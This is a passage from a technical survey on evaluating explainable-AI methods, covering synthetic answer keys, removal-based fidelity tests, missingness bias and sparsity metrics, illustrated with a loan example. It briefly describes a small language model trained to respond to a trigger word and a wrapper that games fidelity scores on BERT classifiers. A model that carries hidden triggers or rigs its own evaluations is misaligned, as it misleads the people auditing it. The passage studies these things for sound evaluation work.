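For someone who has never missed a payment, SHAP correctly ranks high debt first, while the coefficient key ranks the missed payment first. Ranked by size, these SHAP values have a correlation of only 0.4 with the key and a top-1 agreement of 0, even though they were calculated correctly.

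OpenXAI's settings support this reading. It computes SHAP values with Kernel SHAP from Captum, a software library of explainers, using 500 samples per explanation. The listed settings don't specify a baseline, but if it were zero, the SHAP value on the weighted sum would be $w_i x_i$, which matches gradient × input up to a common factor. The two explainers have the same score on HELOC, to three decimals, and similar scores on several other datasets. Sampling error may account for some of the differences, since 23 features have over eight million subsets. But it can't be the main reason for SHAP's low score, because gradient × input uses no sampling and scores just as low.

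Integrated gradients also scored 1.000, but only because Agarwal and colleagues switched off the software's usual multiplication by $(x_i - x'_i)$. This leaves the average gradient, which again gives the coefficients. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients would rank the features exactly as gradient × input does and would also score 0.291.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) makes the same criticism, that OpenXAI treats a single explanation as ideal for every input, which favours gradients and LIME. The criticism supports the paper's case for its own rival explainer, whose output resembles SHAP's, but it is correct. An explainer that returned the model's coefficients for every applicant would score perfectly on all six agreement measures. Including such an explainer in the suite as a control would have exposed the problem immediately.

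The coefficients are still useful because they show that missing a payment would raise the applicant's risk score by 0.5. The SHAP values explain the difference between her present score and the average. A refusal letter needs the SHAP values, and advice about what to avoid needs the coefficients. A benchmark suite should state which of the two its answer key represents and score only the explainers that are meant to provide it.

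### Building the model by hand

Handcrafted models avoid Faber and colleagues' objection because the builder knows which features the model uses. XAI-Units, by Lee and colleagues, pairs synthetic datasets with networks whose weights the researchers set themselves. Each pair tests one small behaviour, like a unit test in software. The simplest network computes a weighted sum. In another, one feature changes the weight of a second, as when salary counts differently for older and younger borrowers. In a third, features cancel each other. Lee and colleagues compare this to a medical model that normally treats an ordinary temperature as reassuring, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.

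For most of the tables, the answer key is the change in output when a feature is set to a baseline of zero. Lee and colleagues ran seven explainers on 1,000 test points, repeated everything five times, and did the same with ordinary trained networks. The scores below are mean squared errors against the answer key, so lower is better. Shapley sampling, like Kernel SHAP, approximates Shapley values.

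| Behaviour and network | Integrated gradients | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, handcrafted | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Interaction, handcrafted | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Interaction, trained | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.074 | 0.104 |
| Conflict, handcrafted | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| Conflict, trained | 0.060 | 0.574 | 0.068 | 0.253 |

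Kernel SHAP has no error on the weighted sum in XAI-Units, which is nearly the opposite of its result in OpenXAI. The model is linear in both cases, but the results differ because XAI-Units uses $w_i x_i$ as the correct attribution for each feature.

On the conflict test, Kernel SHAP's error is more than eight times that of Shapley sampling. Both estimate the same quantity, so most of the gap must come from the approximation and its settings. But even exact Shapley values would differ from the answer key. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the output and a second feature cancels it. The answer key is computed by removing the cancelling feature first, which gives −3 for that feature and +3 for the other. Shapley values average over both orders of removal and give −1.5 and +1.5. Integrated gradients fail because, according to Lee and colleagues, the conflict pushes the gradients inside the handcrafted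 network to zero, so neither feature gets any credit. They suspect that trained networks spread the conflict over many neurons, which would explain why integrated gradients do better there.

The tests are most convincing as a way to find faults in software. DeepLIFT explains a network's output by tracing differences from a baseline back through the network. It should assign zero importance to features that don't affect a classifier's decision, but Captum's version had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalisation step at the wrong layer. When they corrected the step, the error fell to zero.

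XAI-Units is weaker on images and text, where the models are trained. It treats the object's outline as the correct answer for an image. On a balanced dataset, three explainers placed about 95% of their attribution inside the outline for a convolutional network. When certain objects usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the share fell to about half. The drop probably reflects the network's learned use of the background, so a low score there is weak evidence against the explainer. For text, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever the word "Bumfuzzle" appeared. Removing one word at a time to identify the trigger earned a perfect score of 1.000 on one version of the model but only 0.078 on a version that had kept its general abilities, even though both versions responded to the trigger every time.

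### Measuring the key by intervention

The third approach takes the key from the trained model's own behaviour, so the model doesn't have to be perfect or handmade. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the importance of part $S_j$ of an input as

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the input after the intervention. They start from FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The training images include birds with parts missing, so the model has seen such inputs before and the intervention doesn't take it into unfamiliar territory.

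The framework covers three types of data. For images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduce the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. For time series, they trace each silhouette and record the outline's distance from the centre at up to 1,251 points, so removing a wing from the picture changes the corresponding stretch of the series. For tables, they use three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the intervention lowers one feature by one step.

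They score explanations mainly by similarity. To calculate it, they rescale the explanation and the answer key so that each sums to 1, then add up the smaller of the two values for each part. A perfect match scores 1.

| Explainer | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
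| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |

The near-perfect score for gradients on tables is another artefact of the key. The key is built by lowering each feature by 0.01 and recording the change in output, which is also how one would estimate a gradient numerically. In a simplified linear version of the task, $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.125x_3$, at the point (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), the one-step key gives the features shares of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Exact Shapley values with a baseline of zero give 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and their similarity to the key is 0.68. So Kernel SHAP's published score of 0.601 is not evidence that it malfunctioned. Too few samples is also unlikely to explain the score, because three features have only eight subsets.

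The image results depend heavily on the metric. LIME came last on similarity but first, with 0.932, on a measure of how well an explanation separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. Gradients scored 0.500 on that measure, no better than chance. The similarity scores also varied widely between images, with standard deviations above 0.4 for the gradient methods, so the order of the top few methods means little.

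Kernel SHAP probably collapsed on time series because of how it was configured. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues treated every time step as a separate feature and used few background examples to save computation, and they mention both choices as possible causes. They may well be right that different families of explainers suit different modalities, but these comparisons change the explainers' settings along with the data.

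### One linear model, four keys

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, uses yet another key. His linear task has 20 features, of which five matter, and the key is the size of $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, the same form as SHAP. The four benchmarks would thus mark a linear model in these ways:

| Benchmark | Key for feature $i$ | Explainer that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | $w_i$ | Plain gradients |
| XAI-Units | $w_i x_i$ | SHAP with a zero baseline, gradient × input |
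| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | $0.01\,w_i$ | Plain gradients |
| Katakam | size of $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$ | SHAP with the mean as baseline |

SHAP's rank correlation on Katakam's linear task was 0.642, well above its 0.291 on HELOC but below LIME's 0.696. The answer key for this task comes from the formula that generated the data, so Faber and colleagues' objection applies to it. Katakam scores only correctly classified points to reduce the problem, but a model can classify a point correctly using the wrong features.

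Ties also lower the scores. Fifteen of the 20 features have a true importance of exactly zero, so they share one rank in the answer key. An explainer that orders the five real features perfectly but gives the rest tiny, unequal attributions can reach a correlation of only about 0.76. The best explainer on this task, Katakam's own, scored 0.707, which is close to that practical maximum. Feature agreement with $k=5$ avoids this penalty.

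### From synthetic data to real domains

SynthGauss deliberately leaves out the correlated features that are common in real credit and medical records. Users can add correlations by changing one setting, but then the proof that an ideal model follows the key no longer holds. Interventions have a similar limitation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could train their model on birds without wings, but a hospital can't retrain a model already in use on altered records without changing the model. If it instead deletes a blood-pressure reading, it has to invent a replacement, which risks the same implausible combinations as in credit tables.

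Unit tests also don't measure how often each behaviour occurs in practice. Integrated gradients had no error on handcrafted interactions but a considerable error on handcrafted conflicts. A lender can't tell which result matters more without knowing how common conflicts are in its own model, which is part of what it hoped to learn from the explainer.

In the one direct comparison here between synthetic and real data, Katakam's explainer had the best rank correlation on all three synthetic tasks but came last of five on Adult Income, in a test that removes features and retrains the model. He attributes this to the retraining test measuring importance across the whole dataset, while the synthetic test measures it for individual cases. The five explainers were also within 0.007 of one another on Adult Income, so the explainer that led clearly on synthetic tasks differed negligibly from the others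 on real data.

A lender can narrow the gap by keeping its actual applicants' data, with all its correlations, and replacing its model with a formula whose weights, interactions and cancellations are known. Once the lender has chosen a definition of importance, the formula provides an exact answer key. An explainer that fails on the formula under its own definition of importance is a poor candidate for the real model. One that passes still has to be tested on the real model, which is bound to be more complicated than any formula the lender would write.

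## Fidelity tests that remove or change features

A lender can test an explanation of its real model without knowing the correct explanation, by removing items from a borrower's file and measuring how the risk score changes. If the explanation lists a missed payment as the most important factor, removing it should lower the score more than removing anything else. Tests like this need only the model, the data and the explanation.

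### Deletion, insertion and fixed cutoffs

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features by attribution, largest first.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as zero or the dataset's average, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until no features are left.
4. Plot the output against the share of features removed and calculate the area under the curve.

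If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ of its $n$ features are gone, the trapezoid rule gives

$$\text{deletion area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

Deletion tests remove features in order of attribution. A good explanation makes the model's output drop sharply early on, so a lower area under the output curve is better. Insertion tests start with every feature at its neutral value and restore them in order of attribution, so a higher area is better.

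For the refused applicant with all four flags, the neutral value is 0:

| Explainer | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Deletion area | Insertion area | Drop from removing the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.2375 | 0.6625 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.4375 | 0.4625 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.5625 | 0.3375 | 0 |
| Random order | 0.9, 0.675, 0.45, 0.225, 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

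C gives three flags the same attribution of zero, so its row is an average over the possible orders of those three.

B does better than a random order on deletion area but worse on the top feature. It wrongly ranks the new job first and the missed payment third, but it ranks the irrelevant telephone flag last, which is just enough to beat a random order over the whole curve. A refusal letter lists only one or two reasons, so for this purpose the first removals matter more than the full area.

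The model here is a plain sum, so the two areas add up to 0.9 for any order, and the insertion test adds no information. The two tests can disagree when features interact. In the second lender's model, either of two flags is enough for a score of 1. A flag looks useless when it alone is removed, because the score stays at 1, but decisive when it alone is restored, because the score rises from 0 to 1.

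Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual metrics for text, stop at a fixed cutoff. If $e$ is the set of top features and $f$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(e)$$

where $f(e)$ is the output when only the top features remain. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. With a cutoff of one flag, A scores 0.5 and 0.4, B scores 0.1 and 0.8, and C scores 0 and 0.9. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, including Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, so it is worth checking the direction before comparing numbers.

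### Changing values instead of removing them

OpenXAI nudges features instead of removing them. Its prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average change in output when small random noise hits the top $k$ features, and its prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same for all the others:

$$PGI = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{noise on top } k}\,|f(x) - f(x')|, \qquad PGU = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{noise on the rest}}\,|f(x) - f(x')|$$

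A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU.

Adding small noise to a feature measures how steeply the model's output changes with that feature. In a linear model, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on feature $i$ moves the output by about $0.8\,\sigma|w_i|$ on average, whatever the applicant's own value. For the applicant with high debt, a new job and no missed payments, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ on the missed-payment flag moves her score by 0.040, and the same noise on the debt flag moves it by 0.024. PGI therefore rates an explainer higher if it ranks the missed-payment flag first. A removal test rates an explainer higher if it ranks debt first, because removing her high debt lowers her score by 0.3, while removing the missed-payment flag changes nothing, since it is already 0.

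PGI therefore isn't an independent check on OpenXAI's coefficient-based answer key. On the HELOC logistic regression, Agarwal and colleagues report a PGI of 0.076 for gradients and LIME, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for the random explainer. SHAP again looks barely better than the random explainer, for much the same reason as before.

Infidelity tests the attributions themselves and not just their order. In the version that removes features, it takes many random subsets $S$ and compares the fall in output with the sum of the attributions in $S$:

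$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x \setminus S)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Lower scores are better. If each flag has an even chance of being in $S$, A scores 0, B scores 0.08 and C scores 0.29. Doubling all of A's attributions also gives 0.29, so a correct explanation on the wrong scale ties with C, which attributes everything to the telephone. The squared error is fair only to explainers whose attributions are in the same units as the output, and plain gradients often aren't.

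*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squared error with a correlation, which ignores scale. Higher scores are now better. A scores 1 whether or not its attributions are doubled, B scores 0.54 and C scores 0. The paper still calls this measure infidelity, so a higher "infidelity" score can be better in one paper and worse in another.

Guo and colleagues also prove that one explanation could be best on ten removal metrics at once, including deletion, insertion and their version of infidelity. The proof assumes that some explanation has the highest possible correlation for every choice of subsets, but none does for the second lender's model. If the test removes nothing, then the first flag, then both, the best attribution for the first flag is zero. The same is true of the second flag if the test removes that one first. An explanation that gives both flags zero can't account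 for the score. Interactions like this between features may be one reason fidelity metrics disagreed in LATEC.

### Inputs the model has never seen

The loan example is unusually easy because removing the missed payment leaves an ordinary applicant. In other cases, removing a feature can produce an unrealistic input, such as an X-ray with black squares on it or a patient record with a blood pressure of zero. If the output then changes, the cause may be the loss of an important feature or the strangeness of the input.

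*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a model that correctly detected a tumour in a complete brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the image changed the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. In a deletion test, an explainer that ranked those irrelevant parts first would get credit for the fall in the tumour score.

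This systematic shift towards certain classes is known as missingness bias. The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class on altered inputs ($q_c$) and on clean ones ($p_c$):

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model classifies half of the clean scans as healthy but 90% of the altered ones, the bias is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37$. A bias of zero means the model predicts each class equally often on clean and altered scans.

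The measure can both miss and exaggerate errors. If equal numbers of scans flip in each direction, the score is zero even though many predictions have changed. A sensible model that has lost all its evidence should always choose the most common class, but if 70% of clean cases belong to that class, it gets a bias of $\ln(1/0.7) = 0.36$. The measure is therefore most informative when only a few features are missing.

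### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use better replacement values. A builder can replace a removed feature with its average, average the output over several plausible values, or have a second model generate realistic content. Sridhar and colleagues found that simple replacements performed inconsistently, and they warn that elaborate ones can introduce artefacts of their own. ROAD (remove and debias), a 2022 method for images, needs no retraining and replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Neighbouring columns in a credit table aren't related the way neighbouring pixels are, so the method can't be applied directly to tables.

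ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with the problem by training a new model on altered inputs, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. The builder removes the top-ranked features from every training example, trains the same kind of model from scratch, and measures how much accuracy falls. This takes a lot of computation. Testing six explainers at five removal levels with five random seeds requires training 150 new models for each dataset. ROAR also scores an explainer as a whole and cannot assess any one explanation, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

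Hsia and colleagues object that ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one being explained. This matters in practice when features are correlated. If late fees carry nearly the same information as missed payments, a model retrained without missed payments will lose almost no accuracy. ROAR would then give a low score to an explainer that had correctly identified missed payments as important to the original model.

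Developers can instead train the original model on randomly masked inputs, so that altered inputs resemble its training data and they don't have to train a new model for every test. This only works for people who can change the model.

Some models can handle missing values without replacements, including ensembles of decision trees built with the widely used program XGBoost. Sridhar and colleagues found that leaving values blank in XGBoost made missingness bias worse on two medical tables, one on breast cancer and one on fetal heart monitoring. A likely reason is that accepting blanks doesn't help much if the training data contained few of them.

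Their own remedy, MCal, leaves the model alone and corrects its output. If $z$ is the list of raw scores that the model gives to each class, MCal calculates

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

MCal chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output on an altered input matches the model's prediction on the original. For two classes, it fits only six numbers. The bias grows with the share of features removed, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of removal. They tested MCal on three sets of medical images, two sets of medical questions and three medical tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did, without reducing accuracy on unaltered inputs.

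The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores with the corrected model. But the correction is fitted to keep the model's original prediction when features are missing, which is what sufficiency measures, so the scores could improve even if the explanations did not. Running a random explainer on both versions would help show how much of the gain comes from the correction alone. The corrected model also differs slightly from the original, so a hospital that explains the corrected model should also use its predictions.

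### How reliable the scores are

Tomsett and colleagues ran an early check on removal metrics in 2019. They used one convolutional network, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, and 10,000 test images. They scored four explainers, along with an edge detector that outlines the objects in a picture without consulting the model at all. One of their metrics was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in output over the first $L$ removals:

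$$AOPC = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

They then averaged it over all the images. The results depended heavily on details that papers often leave out:

- **Replacement colour.** Gradient × input came first when average colours replaced the removed pixels, and SHAP came first when random colours did.
- **Order of removal.** Removing the least important pixels first should give the same ranking of explainers as removing the most important first, but it nearly reversed it. The edge detector was among the best on this version of the test.
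- **Choice of image.** Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if every image ranks the explainers in the same order and 0 if the orders agree no better than chance. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The edge detector did well because of how the test altered the pictures, even though it uses no information about the model. It gives low importance to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information.

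An overall average can still be useful when agreement between images is low. With 10,000 images, Tomsett and colleagues could estimate each explainer's average very precisely. But these averages are a poor guide to which explainer will be best on the next image, which is what a doctor looking at one scan needs to know. They also stress that they tested only one model, and that their results show these problems can occur, not that they always do. They recommend running the same checks on any new model and dataset, which a benchmark suite can do with little extra work because it already has the scores for each input.

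### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Since these metrics depend on how a model treats altered inputs, someone who controls the model can manipulate the scores. Hsia and colleagues showed this with text classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or was missing them. A wrapper passed complete texts to the original classifier, set the probability of the original prediction to 0 when the highlighted words were missing, and set it to 1 when only those words remained.

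The predictions and explanations for complete texts stayed the same, but the scores rose sharply. These are the comprehensiveness scores for film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted:

| Explainer | Original model | Wrapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights on the wrapped model scored better than every real explainer did on the original model. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 92.4. On two of the other four datasets, the wrapper occasionally misclassified complete texts as altered, and F1 fell by up to 1.5 points.

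A separate evaluator doesn't solve the problem either. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposed EVAL-X, which trains a second model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can recover the correct label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues passed this test with highlights that revealed nothing about how the classifier had reached its prediction. They highlighted the words most typical of whatever label the classifier had predicted. With ten such words, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, close to the classifier's own 92.5%.

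How serious this is depends on who supplies the model. Someone submitting a new explainer to a suite with fixed models, such as OpenXAI, can't add a wrapper, but a vendor reporting fidelity scores for its own model can. A lender should therefore run the tests itself and include a random explainer. If random explanations score 0.65, something is wrong with either the metric or the model.

Developers can still tune an explainer to the metrics when the model is fixed. Guo and colleagues trained their explainer, DeepFaith, on explanations that scored well on ten removal metrics, then reported that it had the best overall results on the same ten. This shows that the training worked, but testing DeepFaith on handmade models with known answers would be better evidence of fidelity.

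Ordinary changes to a model can also raise scores. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, trained a classifier to be less sensitive to small changes in its input and to focus on words that integrated gradients marked as important. On short film reviews, DeepLIFT's sufficiency score rose from 0.42 to 0.71 (higher is better), while that of random highlights fell from 0.38 to 0.30. The explainer was the same in both cases, so a fidelity score depends on the model as well as the explainer. A benchmark that changes its models therefore can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

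### Comparing scores across domains

Raw scores depend on how sensitive a model is and how many features it has. In Agarwal and colleagues' PGI results, the best explainer scored 0.076 on HELOC's logistic regression. The same score would be mediocre on Adult Income, where the best explainer scored 0.126 and the random explainer scored 0.043.

The correction for chance used for top-five scores also works here, with the random explainer's score as the chance level and the score of the best known order of features in place of the maximum of 1:

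$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{best} - \text{random}}$$

The result is 0 for chance and 1 for the best order, and the formula works whether high or low raw scores are good. In the loan example, it makes B's mixed performance easier to see:

| Explainer | Deletion area | Drop from removing the top feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.06 | −0.45 |
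| C | −0.53 | −0.82 |

With only four flags, a builder can find the best order by trying all 24 orders. With more features, a search can usually find only a good order. Using the top explainer in the suite as the maximum is easier, but then every score changes when someone adds a better explainer. By that method, SHAP's PGI is 0.16 on HELOC and 0.23 on Adult Income.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, show that fidelity scores can mislead when the domain changes. They trained BERT classifiers on one kind of review and tested the explanations on others. Explanations often seemed more faithful on unfamiliar reviews than on the kind used for training, even though the scores were corrected for the model's response to an empty input. Their normalised sufficiency is $(S - S_0)/(1 - S_0)$, where $S$ is one minus the fall in probability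 when only the highlighted words remain, and $S_0$ is the same quantity for an empty input.

The random explainer accounts for much of this. These are the comprehensiveness scores for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews:

| Test data | DeepLIFT | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

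DeepLIFT's apparent improvement disappears when the random score is subtracted, because the classifier was simply more sensitive to missing words on unfamiliar text. With another classifier, trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on grocery reviews, random highlights scored 0.27, higher than both DeepLIFT (0.25) and attention weights (0.22). Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an explainer on new data only if it beats the random one, and suggest treating a larger gap as a sign of greater fidelity.

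The correction has limits, because a random explainer doesn't alter an input the way a real one does. On an image, random removal scatters small holes, whereas a real explainer may remove one solid patch. If one of the altered images is much less like the model's training data than the other, the difference in scores will partly reflect the shape of the holes. A control that removes a solid patch from a random place would help show how much this matters.

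### Text and language models

In text, a test can remove a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a placeholder. Deletion shortens the sentence and can make it ungrammatical, while a placeholder may be a word the model has never seen in that position. A suite needs to report which method it uses, just as an image suite needs to report its replacement colour.

The number of words removed matters too. Hsia and colleagues remove the top 10%, while Chrysostomou and Aletras average over 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Percentages make long and short texts easier to compare, although 10% of a 20-word review is only two words.

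*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. The top pair of phrases contains more words than the top single word, so removing it would naturally have a larger effect. Sun and colleagues therefore remove the same number of words for each type. Single words did better on comprehensiveness, while pairs of phrases did better on sufficiency. Phrases may do better on sufficiency because they still read like normal language when the other words are removed, which would be an advantage unrelated to fidelity.

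Sun and colleagues also count how often the predicted label changes, instead of measuring how far the probability falls. This count is easy to understand but loses detail. In the first lender's model, removing high debt lowers the refused applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.6, while removing the telephone flag leaves it at 0.9. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5, neither removal changes the decision, so the two features look equally unimportant.

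The same metrics work on large language models when the answer is one of a fixed set of options, as in the multiple-choice medical questions that Sridhar and colleagues used with Llama 3.1. An open-ended reply has no single class probability. One substitute is the probability that the model would give its original reply to the shortened prompt, averaged over the words so that long replies aren't penalised. Some commercial services don't provide the word probabilities needed to calculate this.

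Language models can also write explanations of their own answers, which need a different form of removal test. The counterfactual test changes the input and, when the change affects the model's answer, checks whether the explanation mentions the change. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that a model can get a perfect score on every dataset by mentioning everything. Like the output of a constant explainer, such an explanation doesn't depend on what affected the answer. A suite that uses this test should therefore include, as a control, an explanation that repeats the whole input, and report how much the model's own explanations differ from it in length and score.

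## Measuring sparsity

Sparsity metrics measure how few features carry most of an explanation's weight. They are useful because an explanation that repeats the whole input can pass some fidelity tests but be too long for a refusal letter, which has room for only a few reasons. Most sparsity metrics use only the list of attributions, so they are quick to compute but don't measure whether the attributions are correct.

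### Four metrics

The simplest metric counts the features whose attribution is larger than a threshold $t$. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) sets $t = 0.01$. Its formula does not take absolute values, so it leaves out features that lowered the score. The applicant with high debt, a new job and no missed payments had SHAP values of −0.05, 0.18, 0.07 and 0. Her count is 2 by this formula and 3 with absolute values. Absolute values are the better choice if a letter should also mention what helped her.

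The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, needs no threshold. For $n$ features it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \big|\,|\phi_i| - |\phi_j|\,\big|}{2n \sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

The Gini index is 0 when all $n$ features have equal attributions and rises to $1 - 1/n$ when one feature has all the attribution, so a higher value means a sparser explanation.

Entropy, which *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) proposed as a measure of complexity, first turns the attributions into shares of the total:

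$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

It is 0 when one feature has everything and $\ln n$ when all shares are equal, so lower is sparser.

Effective complexity is the only one of the four that requires running the model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define it as the smallest number of top-ranked features that keep the output within a tolerance $\epsilon$ while all the other features vary:

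$$k^* = \min\{k : \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x), f(x_{T_k}, X_{\text{rest}}))\,] < \epsilon\}$$

Here $x_{T_k}$ holds the top $k$ features at their actual values, $X_{\text{rest}}$ draws the others at random, and $\ell$ measures the error.

For the refused applicant with all four flags, any flags not held fixed can be drawn independently at the rates used earlier, such as 40% for high debt and 30% for a new job. If only her missed payment is held fixed, the model's score falls short of 0.9 by $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.25$ on average. Holding her high debt fixed as well reduces this error to 0.07, which is within a tolerance of 0.1, so explanation A has an effective complexity of 2.

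| Metric | Needs the model | Sparser is | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count above 0.01 | No | Lower | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gini index | No | Higher | 0.472 | 0.472 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | No | Lower | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Effective complexity | Yes | Lower | 2 | 3 | 3.67 |

C's effective complexity is an average over the possible orders of its three tied flags.

B contains the same numbers as A in a different order, so the first three metrics give both the same scores. C gets the best possible score on all three, although the model ignores the telephone flag. Effective complexity ranks A first and C last because it depends on whether the top-ranked features matter to the model, so it is partly a test of fidelity.

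The difference also shows up in real text. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez explained how a neural network classified one news excerpt by topic. Plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients each gave non-zero attributions to 25 words, so they tied on a simple count. Their effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6. When the researchers kept those top words and replaced the rest with random ones, the predicted topic stayed the same in 77%, 75% and 76% of the altered texts, so integrated gradients did about as well with six words as plain gradients did with 17. This was a single excerpt, so it doesn't establish that integrated gradients are usually sparser.

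### Thresholds and the number of features

The count depends heavily on the threshold. A has three features above 0.01, two above 0.2 and one above 0.4. A low count can also leave out much of the explanation. If one feature has an attribution of 0.5 and forty others have 0.009 each, the count at a threshold of 0.01 is 1, but the forty small features make up 42% of the total attribution.

A fixed threshold is even less suitable for comparing a table with an image. Suppose an explainer spreads a total attribution of 0.9 evenly over all the features. In a table with 7 features, each gets 0.13 and the count is 7, the worst possible score. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel gets 0.00002 and the count is 0, so the least selective explanation possible looks perfectly sparse. Setting the threshold as a share of the largest attribution, such as 5%, fixes this because all 50,176 pixels then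 count.

The Gini index doesn't depend on the scale of the attributions, but it does depend on the number of features. Its maximum is 0.857 for 7 features and almost exactly 1 for an image. Dividing by the maximum corrects for this difference in range, but irrelevant features can still raise the index. If the first lender adds four more flags that its model ignores, the letter would still list the same three reasons, but A's Gini index would rise from 0.472 to 0.736, or from 0.63 to 0.84 after the correction.

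Preparing the data can have the same effect. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used a mushroom dataset whose 22 categorical features became 120 columns of zeros and ones. Each mushroom has ones in 22 columns and zeros in the other 98. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign zero attribution to those 98, so the Gini index is at least 0.82 even if the other 22 have equal attributions.

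Chalasani and colleagues dealt with this by reporting how much higher the Gini index was than for an ordinary model trained on the same data. A benchmark suite could similarly report how much each explainer's score differs from a reference explainer's on the same model and dataset. The differences are still not fully comparable, because an explainer can't gain much on a dataset where the reference already scores 0.95.

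Sparsity, like fidelity, depends on the model as well as the explainer. Chalasani and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to maximize the model's errors. On a tabular dataset of spam emails, adversarial training raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.17 and lowered accuracy by 0.9%.

A more direct way to compare a table with an image is to score the units a person will see. For the table, these are the original features, with their columns summed as before, and for the image, they are regions of the picture, with the attributions in each added up. "Three of 7 features" and "three of 40 regions" then both describe three things to look at. The result depends on how the suite's builder draws the regions, so the builder has to publish them. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez doubt that one metric can cover both explanations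 that score groups of pixels and those that score individual pixels, which is another reason to convert them to the same units first.

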